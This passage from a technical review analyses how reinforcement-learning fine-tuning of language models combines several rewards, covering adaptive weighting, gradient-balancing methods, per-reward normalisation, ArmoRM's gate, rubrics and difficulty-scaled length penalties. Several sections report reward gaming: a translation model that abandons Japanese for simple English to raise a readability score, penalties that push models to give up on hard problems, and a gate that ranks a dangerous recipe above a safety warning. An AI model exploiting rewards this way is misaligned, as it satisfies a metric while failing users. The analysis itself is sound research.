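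Their first algorithm starts with weights that a person has chosen. After each update, it tests the model on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the amount that the new result adds to the hypervolume of the best earlier results. In the next update, it multiplies every response's total reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV).

The multiplier is 0.5 if the latest result adds nothing and about 0.8 if it adds 0.2. Because the same multiplier applies to all three rewards, their relative weights never change. The combined reward is still a fixed linear mixture, with an overall size that varies from one update to the next.

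The researchers tried three sets of weights. The accuracy-focused set gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and the other two rewards 0.25 each, the balanced set weights all three equally, and the efficiency-focused set gives accuracy 0.25 and the others 0.375 each. They trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. The table lists accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity.

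| Algorithm and weights | Fixed size | Hypervolume-guided | Better on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 | Yes |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 | No |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 | No |
| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 | Yes |
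| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 | No |
| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 | Yes |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 | No |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 | Yes |
| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 | No |

The algorithm had a modest advantage, improving all three measures in four of the nine settings and 19 of the 27 individual measurements. In two of the RLOO settings, responses became about 135 tokens longer. In the best GRPO result, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. That is about the same as the standard error of a single accuracy measurement on 500 problems, although testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

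Each figure is also an average over a training run's undominated checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in the run. Such averages can mislead, because one extra undominated checkpoint with very short but often wrong answers makes the run's front larger while lowering its average accuracy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that better averages don't guarantee a better front, and they also plot the fronts.

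Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same number changes nothing. If Lu and colleagues used the standard formula, the hypervolume multiplier had essentially no effect on their GRPO runs, and the improvement from 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 to 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 is mostly run-to-run variation.

In RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier can act like a learning rate that rises after progress. A similar effect may explain why the balanced weights received the largest multipliers in the REINFORCE runs but gave worse results than the other two sets. Lu and colleagues suggest that the updates became too aggressive. REINFORCE runs with identical settings also converged at very different speeds, so they trained each model three times and reported the fastest run.

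The other baseline, PAMA, scored only 0.360 / 1936 / 0.385 with GRPO. Lu and colleagues had to reimplement it because its code was not public. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so an average of 1,936 suggests that many were cut off before reaching an answer. The result is therefore very weak evidence about PAMA as its developers designed it.

### Weights that follow the gradients

The second algorithm from Lu and colleagues does change the weights. It starts with equal weights and calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each reward, which is the direction that raises that reward fastest. It then measures each reward's influence,

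Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃),

multiplies each weight by exp(η Iᵢ / μ), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here η is the learning rate, and a larger μ makes the weights change more slowly. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others.

For example, suppose the gradients for accuracy and clarity are both (1, 0), and the gradient for conciseness is (0, 1). The three gradients add up to (2, 1), so the influences are 2, 2 and 1. With η/μ = 0.1, one update moves the weights from a third each to 0.344, 0.344 and 0.312. In training, accuracy and clarity also pushed the model in similar directions while conciseness pushed it in a different one, and the weight on conciseness soon settled near 0.2. Most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

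| GRPO run | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused, fixed | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Balanced, fixed | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Efficiency-focused, fixed | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based weights | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Efficiency-focused, fixed, from the hypervolume experiment | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The gradient-based weights clearly beat the three fixed sets in the same experiment. But the last row, from the hypervolume experiment, has the same length, nearly the same accuracy and slightly lower clarity. The two experiments used different training settings. For the gradient-based weights and their baselines, the learning rate fell during training, and the researchers practically switched off clipping, a standard safeguard against large updates. With the same fixed weights, responses averaged 842 tokens under one experiment's settings and 650 under the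 other's, so the settings affected length as much as the adaptive weights did.

The fixed weights on conciseness were 0.25, 0.333 and 0.375, all higher than the 0.2 that the algorithm settled on. Training with the algorithm's final weights held fixed would show whether changing them during training matters. The adaptive run produced the shortest responses in its experiment even though it ended with the lowest weight on conciseness, another sign that stated weights don't reliably predict results.

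The algorithm also has a fixed sum as its goal. Lu and colleagues derive the update by choosing the weights that would most improve the equal-weight average of all the objectives after the next step. Better results would therefore mean that changing the weights during training is a good way to maximise an equal-weight sum. Even that is uncertain, because for a small step of a given length, no direction raises the sum faster than its own gradient. Any benefit has to come from larger steps or from effects that build up over many steps.

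The gradient-based method reached its best checkpoints in about six fewer steps on average, out of roughly 70. But its runs took about 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume-guided method on the same hardware.

Lu and colleagues also tested models with a harder trade-off. With Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortening the responses consistently lowered accuracy, and the new methods helped little. The large gains came on models whose responses could become shorter and clearer without losing accuracy, a change that raises the weighted sum under any positive weights.

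### Following several gradients at once

GAPO and PAMA both build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for an update that improves every objective. MGDA takes a weighted average of the objectives' gradients, choosing the nonnegative weights that make the average as short as possible. A small step in that direction improves every objective unless the average is zero, in which case the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves them all.

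At a Pareto stationary point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the fixed sum with those weights also has a zero gradient. In a dent in the front, that point could be a minimum or a saddle of the sum rather than a maximum. MGDA could therefore stop at a point that ordinary training on a weighted sum would leave. However, MGDA doesn't let the developer choose the point, and reaching a Pareto stationary point doesn't show that the front has a dent.

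*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) addresses the tendency of the smallest gradient to control the update in MGDA. Suppose helpfulness has the gradient (1, 0) and safety has (0, 2). MGDA gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the update is (0.8, 0.4), which improves both objectives at the same rate. If helpfulness has a small gradient because the model is already nearly as helpful as it can be, safety also improves slowly.

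GAPO first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p. With p = 1 in the example, safety improves twice as fast as helpfulness. With p = 2, safety improves four times as fast, and the update points in the direction (1, 2), the same direction as the plain equal-weight sum that GAPO is meant to replace. With p = 2, the two directions match whenever the gradients are perpendicular.

The GAPO experiments trained Mistral-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, using the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The same two models also produced the test scores.

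| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, so the rescaling apparently helped. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less fair, because the starting model already met a cost limit of 0. Harmlessness here is the cost with its sign reversed, and the starting model's average cost was −1.78. The constraint in Safe RLHF therefore put little pressure on the model to become more harmless.

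In these results, the trade-off curve has no inward bend that would stop a weighted sum from ranking a good compromise first. Choosing between the two single-reward models by coin toss would average about 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, far below GAPO on both. Any weight on helpfulness between 0.26 and 0.85, with the remainder on harmlessness, ranks GAPO with p = 1 first among the seven models. If training on such a sum produces a worse model, the cause is the optimiser.

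Calculating a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of computation, so GAPO uses only the gradients of the network's last layer. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids calculating a gradient for each objective. It uses advantages instead, which measure how much better a response did on a reward than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and replaces MGDA's problem with a simpler one that has an exact solution. Because no advantage is negative, that solution is the smallest advantage.

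If the rule applies to one response at a time, each response counts as its smallest advantage, or as 0 if any advantage is negative. A response with an advantage of 0.8 on sentiment and 0.1 on length counts as 0.1. A response with 2 on sentiment and −0.5 on length counts as 0, although an equal-weight average would reward it. He and Maghsudi prove convergence to a Pareto stationary point, but under this reading training can stop too early. Suppose the model is equally likely to give responses scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on the two rewards. Each falls below average on at least one reward, so PAMA reinforces none of them. But giving only the first two, half the time each, would raise both averages from about 0.48 to 0.5.

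The smallest PAMA experiment trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write film reviews that were both positive and long. Across eight trials, PAMA scored higher than a fixed weighted sum on both rewards. Higher scores on both rewards give a higher weighted sum for any positive weights, so the fixed-sum runs had not reached the maximum of their own sum. PAMA's treatment of negative advantages may account for the difference, since He and Maghsudi introduced it to make training more stable. Training a fixed sum with the same treatment would show how much of the difference comes from PAMA's balancing rule.

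### Effective weights

A reward's effective weight can differ greatly from its stated weight. Suppose a developer gives safety a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1. Among the responses to one prompt, the standard deviation is 0.05 for safety scores and 0.5 for helpfulness scores. Safety then contributes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the variation in the total, and helpfulness contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Safety therefore counts a fifth as much as helpfulness, although the developer meant it to count twice as much.

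*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives that, in GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between each reward and the training signal equals that reward's contribution divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so the correlations are about 0.2 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, also warns about normalising only after adding the rewards.

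Both MO-GRPO and GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalise each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, the contributions become 2 and 1, matching the stated weights. Dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to using weights of 2/0.05 = 40 and 1/0.5 = 2 on the original scores. On a dangerous prompt, where safety scores might have a standard deviation of 2, the weight on the original safety score would be 2/2 = 1. These weights depend on the prompt and, as Olaleye and colleagues pointed out, are largest where a reward varies least. If the 0.05 is random error on a mathematics question, it should have little influence, as it does under plain GRPO.

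### When one reward takes over

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate from English, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. In the Japanese experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with plain GRPO raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese and wrote simple English instead. The same model continued to translate into Japanese when trained with MO-GRPO.

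In the Chinese experiment, the researchers also corrected the readability score by adding a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the starting model, which failed to write Chinese 14.7% of the time. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Not Chinese, original score | Win rate, original score | Not Chinese, repaired score | Win rate, repaired score |
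|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Repairing the score helped plain GRPO about as much as switching to MO-GRPO did. With the repaired score, the two methods differed by only 2.5 points.

In a more direct test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those constants throughout training on the Japanese task. This is a fixed weighted sum of rewards on comparable scales, and it also avoided the failure, so the original problem was bad scaling, which fixed weights could correct. MO-GRPO did slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, though they warn that the constants may not suit other kinds of text.

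They also tested a length reward on general requests, alongside a reward model that tends to score long answers higher. The length reward is 1 when a response is within 10% of a reference answer's length, and falls as the length moves further outside that range. The target length therefore varies with the request, which puts context into the score, as argued for earlier. Plain GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42.

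Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the starting model as the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict. Whether it is best depends on how much length matters to the developer, who might accept a small loss on length for better answers. Training with a range of fixed weights on the length reward would have shown which trade-offs were available. They also say that equal weights can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

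### A length limit in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics with two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
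| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On AIME, all three models were more accurate and broke the limit less often when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems per year, so the largest gain, 6.3 points, amounts to about two problems, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. On the other four benchmarks, GDPO usually gave higher accuracy.

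GDPO probably enforces the length limit better because it penalises rare failures more heavily than GRPO does. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are short enough and half are correct. If GDPO normalises length separately, the one long response gets a length signal of −3.75 before a final rescaling across the batch. Under GRPO, its length contributes only about −1.6 because the divisor also includes the variation in correctness.

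The same length limit hurt accuracy on hard problems but not on easier ones. On the easier MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 93.6% to 93.9% with GDPO. On AIME, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's fell by 6.8. Normalising the rewards separately reduced the losses but didn't allow the longer answers that hard problems needed.

Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions changed the share of overlong AIME responses by no more than 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. The researchers attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn.

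Two other explanations are consistent with a working weighted sum. First, a range of weights can in theory favour the same policy, so a long plateau followed by a jump would not be surprising. Second, GRPO cancels the length weight on some prompts. If every sampled answer is wrong, only length varies, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a weight of 0.25 the same effect as a weight of 1. The experiment filtered its training samples and may have dropped many such prompts, but a weaker form of the effect remains when only one or two answers are correct.

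### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

One experiment comes closest to isolating a limit of the weighted sum. It changes the length reward so that a short response earns it only if the answer is correct. With equal weights, a short correct answer then scores 2, a long correct one 1, and any wrong answer 0.

No weights on the original two rewards can favor brevity only in correct answers, because in a weighted sum brevity has the same value whether the answer is right or wrong. If the weight on brevity is positive, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one, which teaches the model to give up sooner on problems it can't yet solve. Setting the weight to zero removes that incentive, but it also removes the reward for brevity in correct answers.

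With GDPO, the new length reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Accuracy also rose by 1.9 points on AMC, a set of easier competition problems, and by 1.1 points on Olympiad problems, and changed little on the other two benchmarks. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% on AIME but fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks, so the new reward alone did not guarantee better results.

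Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way did better on correctness than models trained with a lower weight on the ordinary length reward. They compared the new reward with a range of weights under the same algorithm, which is better evidence than a comparison with one or two fixed settings. However, the lowest weight they tried was 0.25, and the new reward gained accuracy partly by allowing more long answers. An even lower weight on the ordinary reward might have produced much the same trade-off.

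As with target lengths, the limit is specific to this pair of scores. In the successful GDPO run, "short and correct" was a separate score with a constant stated weight.

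## Experiments with weights that depend on the prompt

A developer can also let the weights change from one prompt to the next. The best-known example is the reward model ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues built because they considered fixed coefficients too rigid. Some researchers have a language model write weighted criteria for each prompt, and others penalise length more heavily on problems the policy usually solves. In experiments that change only the weights, the gains have mostly been small.

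### How ArmoRM computes a score

ArmoRM starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B. Wang and colleagues froze this model and removed its last layer, so it outputs 4,096 numbers, called features, for each pair of prompt and response.

A new linear layer turns the features into 19 scores. Its training data come from eight datasets in which people or language models had rated responses on absolute scales, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. Most examples have ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, and training ignores the missing ratings. Some qualities overlap. For instance, ArmoRM keeps two helpfulness scores because one dataset used about 200 human annotators and another used GPT-4 with different instructions. Five of the 19 scores concern code, and only one of the 19 is a direct rating of safety.

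The next step corrects each score for verbosity:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbose.

Here r_verbose is the verbosity score, one of the 19 scores, and λ_i is a constant unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The researchers chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with r_verbose on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of rated responses.

The last part is the gate, a small neural network that takes the features of the prompt alone and returns 19 weights g_i(x). The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The final score is

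R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) r_i′(x, y).

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets, adjusting it until R predicted which response the judges had preferred. They gave the gate no rule that a dangerous prompt needs a large safety weight, so it could learn this only if such a weight helped to predict the judges' choices.

ArmoRM's resulting scores are close together. Using *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) found average gaps between better and worse responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, compared with 4.5 to 9.4 for a Skywork model. A developer who replaced the Skywork model with ArmoRM would need a much smaller β, or the KL penalty would overwhelm the reward.

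### One verbosity correction for every prompt

The constants λ_i are the same for an essay, a proof and a greeting. The total penalty on verbosity still varies somewhat with the prompt, because the gate changes how much each corrected score counts. Excluding the verbosity score's own term, this penalty is Σ g_i(x) λ_i.

Suppose λ_i is 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness. On a prompt where the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and correctness 0.1, the penalty is 0.56. If the gate reverses those weights, the penalty is 0.24. The penalty changes as a side effect of how the gate weighs the other scores. It always lies between the smallest and largest λ_i, so if all the constants are positive, the gate can't turn it into a bonus. When a user writes "show me why", the credit for an explanation has to come from scores such as helpfulness.

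Like other corrections fitted to a whole dataset, this one can remove the overall correlation and still leave a score that favours long essays and short factual answers.

Results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model still prefers the correct answer when its style changes, suggest that some bias remained. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that ArmoRM chose the correct answer 80.4% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, and 55.8% when the wrong answer did. The corresponding figures for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a single score with no separate verbosity correction, were 97.0% and 86.5%. Style in this test includes formatting as well as length, so the gaps don't measure length bias alone.

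### What the benchmark scores show about the gate

On RewardBench in 2024, ArmoRM did better overall than the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features.

| Category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Wang and colleagues credit both the 19 scores and the gate, but they report no results for the same 19 scores with constant weights.

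With constant weights, ArmoRM would have the same form as the Bradley-Terry model it started from, with different numbers in the last layer. This is because each of the 19 scores is a linear function of the frozen features, and a fixed weighted sum of linear functions is also linear. The gate lets ArmoRM use a different linear function for each prompt. The gain of 5.4 points could come from that flexibility or from training on more ratings and preferences. The researchers could have separated these two explanations by fitting a single last layer to the same million pairs, which would take very little computation.

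Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) came closer to this test in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model, URM, predicts a range for each quality instead of a single score, and combines the results with a gate like ArmoRM's. In their appendix, removing the gate barely changed the RewardBench scores. However, URM learned its qualities from HelpSteer 2, a dataset that rates responses for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, but not safety. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a gate helps by raising the safety weight on dangerous prompts.

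Another comparison by Lou and colleagues suggests that new data explain much of the gain. They added an ordinary layer that predicts quality scores to two existing reward models and trained it on HelpSteer 2. One was the model that ArmoRM was also built on, and its score rose from 84.4 to 88.3. The other had already been trained on HelpSteer 2, and its score fell slightly, from 92.5 to 92.0. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also provides some evidence against crediting the gate with the gain. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM on RewardBench, though its multi-objective part used only 20,000 rated examples and ArmoRM's used 585,400.

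In principle, the best gate is at least as good as the best fixed weights, because a gate can return the same weights for every prompt. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) makes a similar argument for gates that merge the parameters of several language models, in a lemma that some context-dependent gate is not dominated by any fixed one. Such results show that a good gate exists, but not that training on noisy preferences will find it.

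### RewardBench 2

RewardBench has become too easy to tell good reward models apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, made mostly from new prompts written by people. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* lists ArmoRM at 66.5 on this test and its own 8-billion-parameter model at 84.1. The Skywork model is a plain Bradley-Terry model with a single score, trained on 26 million curated pairs. Malik and colleagues reached 72.8 with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size trained on public data. These results show that a reward model can beat ArmoRM by a wide margin without a gate, given better data and a newer starting model. They aren't evidence that gating does harm, because both models build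 on a newer version of Llama than ArmoRM does.

URM allows a closer comparison, because the model it started from is also in the results.

| RewardBench 2 category | Starting model | URM |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Staying on topic | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Several correct answers | 74.1 | 76.5 |
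| Average | 73.1 | 73.9 |

The average gain of 0.8 points combines the effects of the quality scores, the extra training and the gate. The loss on safety amounts to about 7 of 450 prompts.

Even a clear gain on such a test might not carry over to the policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Among reward models that shared the policy's origins and training prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. ArmoRM's score falls in that range, and Wang and colleagues tested it only as a judge of finished responses. Training two policies on the same scores, one with the gate and one with the best constant weights, would settle whether the gate produces a better policy.

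### Criteria written for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write one for each prompt, with a weight for each criterion. This model receives the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Its instructions include adding an optional criterion about conciseness "if brevity is valued".

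Using a separate rubric for each prompt lets the preferred length change with the request, as the two versions of the odd-numbers question require. Suppose the rubric for "just the number" gives 5 points for the correct total and 2 for brevity, while the rubric for "show me why" gives 5 for the total and 4 for an explanation. A correct reply with only the number earns 7 out of 7 on the first prompt and 5 out of 9 on the second. A correct reply with an explanation earns 5 out of 7 and 9 out of 9.

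When a rubric's score is divided by its total points, a safety criterion counts for less as other criteria are added. A criterion worth 3 points makes up 60% of a 5-point rubric but 15% of a 20-point one. Some methods therefore treat serious failures separately. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, divides the weights in this way but gives no credit for the answer or the positive criteria if the response falls into a listed pitfall. *RUBAS* (2026), for models that use software tools, gives a penalty score to any part of the rubric in which the model breaks a strict rule. Its weights can emphasize safety more for some types of task and usefulness more for others.

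Rubrics change the criteria as well as the weights, and the criteria seem to matter more. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models on prompts that each had their own rubric, and varied only the method of combining the scores. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of chat, writing, emotional understanding, science and health.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
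|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto for broken rules | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Emphasis on the lowest score | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Weights predicted by GPT-4o | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Equal weights, adjusted during training | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |

When the criteria fit the prompt, equal weights did nearly as well as GPT-4o's weights. Switching to GPT-4o's weights changed the three models' averages by −0.24, +0.63 and +0.89 points. It improved 14 of the 18 individual results, so there may be a real benefit for the two Qwen3 models, but it is small compared with the 8 to 11 points that all three models gained from training with equal weights.

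The two non-linear rules did worse than the plain sum on all three averages, although similar rules selected the best compromise in the household-cleaners example. These benchmarks mostly measure general quality and don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is where a veto should help most.

The last row comes from Huang and colleagues' method. For each prompt, it estimates the fraction P of the maximum score that the better sampled responses already earn on each criterion. It then multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescales the weights so their total stays the same. If P is 0.9 for one criterion and 0.5 for another, the second criterion's weight increases by a factor of 25 relative to the first's. The weights therefore depend on both the prompt and the policy's current ability.

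This method is sensible for training weak skills but risky for safety. If 95% of responses to a prompt are safe, the method sharply cuts the safety weight, so the few unsafe responses lose little reward. The main results omit response length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain on chat benchmarks.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum of points with a model from educational testing. In the standard version of this model, a response of quality θ meets criterion j with probability

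σ( a_j (θ − b_j) ),

where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and the reward is the estimated quality θ. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method scored 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO on average across four sets of tasks. On hard criteria in medicine and science, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points.

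If the judge checks every criterion, the method ranks responses to a given prompt by the weighted sum Σ a_j s_j, where s_j is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The estimate of θ depends on the judge's verdicts only through this sum. The difficulties affect how far apart the rewards are, but they affect the ranking only if the judge checks different criteria for different responses.

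*CARINOX* (2025) combines several reward models to improve generated images. It tried setting their weights separately for each category of prompt, according to how well each reward model agreed with people on prompts in that category. Even with the correct category labels, the results barely differed from those with equal weights.

### Length penalties that follow difficulty

A constant length penalty is equally strong on easy and difficult problems. Several recent methods instead multiply the penalty on each problem by the model's solve rate, the share of its sampled answers to that problem that are correct. This makes the penalty weaker on problems the model solves less often.

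*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a penalty that grows linearly as a response approaches the maximum length, and multiplies it by the solve rate when the response is correct. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, a long correct answer receives a quarter of the usual penalty. *PACE* (2026) also ties its penalty to the solve rate, on the grounds that a uniform penalty shortens responses to simple and intricate problems alike. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each correct response's length with the average for correct responses, and strengthens the penalty as the number of correct responses rises.

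GRPO adds another reason to scale the length penalty, because the effective weight of even a constant penalty changes with difficulty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the length penalty has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group, and length is unrelated to correctness. The table shows the correlation between the length term and the training signal.

| Solve rate | Constant penalty | Penalty multiplied by solve rate |
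|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | No signal |
| 1/16 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A constant length penalty has the most influence when the policy's attempts at a prompt all succeed or all fail. This is reasonable when they all succeed, because the only possible improvement is then a shorter correct answer. When they all fail, the penalty encourages the policy to give up. Multiplying the penalty by the solve rate removes that pressure.

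*Apriel-Reasoner* removes only part of the problem, because incorrect responses always receive the full penalty. However, this penalty applies only near the maximum length, which limits the damage. *Towards Flash Thinking* avoids the problem by giving incorrect responses no length reward, although a response that exceeds the maximum length gets a reward of −1.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a constant formula to similar effect. Its length factor is

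1 + α / ℓ^γ,

where ℓ is the response's length and α and γ are constants. With γ = 1, one extra token lowers this factor 100 times as much at 200 tokens as at 2,000. Hard problems usually need longer answers, so they face a weaker penalty for each extra token without any estimate of difficulty. The context is in the score, and the weights are constant.

*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) reports that models trained with a solve-rate penalty cut repeated checking on familiar problems and remained thorough on hard ones. *CODA* (2026) objects that such an adaptive penalty still only suppresses length. The penalty is weaker on hard problems but doesn't reward the policy for thinking longer about them, so accuracy may still suffer.

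*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) compares a varying penalty with several constant ones on questions about video, a comparison needed to show that varying the penalty helps. Its method, GRAB, sets the weights on format, accuracy and length separately for each group of responses. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that locate the right part of the video closely enough.

| Weights | Accuracy | Average tokens |
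|---|---|---|
| Equal and constant | 40.6 | 846 |
| Range over four constant settings | 37.8 to 42.9 | 468 to 1,180 |
| Set for each group | 43.4 | 579 |

GRAB was 2.8 points more accurate than equal weights and used about a third fewer tokens, but it was only 0.5 points more accurate than the best constant setting. Accuracy varied by 5.1 points across the constant settings, so choosing a good constant mattered far more for accuracy than letting the weights vary. The sweep covered four values of a single ratio, and a finer one might have found a constant setting that matched GRAB's accuracy.

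A problem's difficulty also doesn't determine how much detail a user wants. A capable model solves the odd-numbers problem every time, whether the user writes "just the number" or "show me why", so a solve-rate penalty favors a short reply to both. The penalty is better suited to hidden reasoning, where the user mostly cares about the answer and the cost. For explanations that someone will read, a rubric with a conciseness criterion is more useful.

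### When the gate gets it wrong

A gate trained on people's choices can learn their biases, including a different bias for each kind of prompt. Suppose judges of coding answers tend to choose the longer one. ArmoRM's verbosity correction removes the average correlation between scores and verbosity across UltraFeedback, but some corrected scores may still rise with length on coding prompts. The gate can predict the judges' choices better by giving those scores more weight on such prompts. Constant weights fitted to the same data would also learn some bias, but they couldn't learn a separate one for each kind of prompt.

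*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines social bias in five reward models, including ArmoRM. Its title is a warning against reading a high benchmark score as evidence of fairness. Testing ArmoRM as a whole can't show whether a bias comes from the gate or from the 19 scores. Repeating the test with the gate's weights replaced by their averages would distinguish the two.

A gate can also misclassify a dangerous prompt as harmless. In the household-cleaners example, the gas recipe scored 9 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, and the warning scored 4 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1, the warning ranks first only when the safety weight is above about 0.56. A gate that classified the question as ordinary housekeeping might set the safety weight to 0.05, which would give the recipe a total of 8.4 and the warning 3.85. A fixed safety weight of two-thirds would rank the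 warning first however the user phrased the question.

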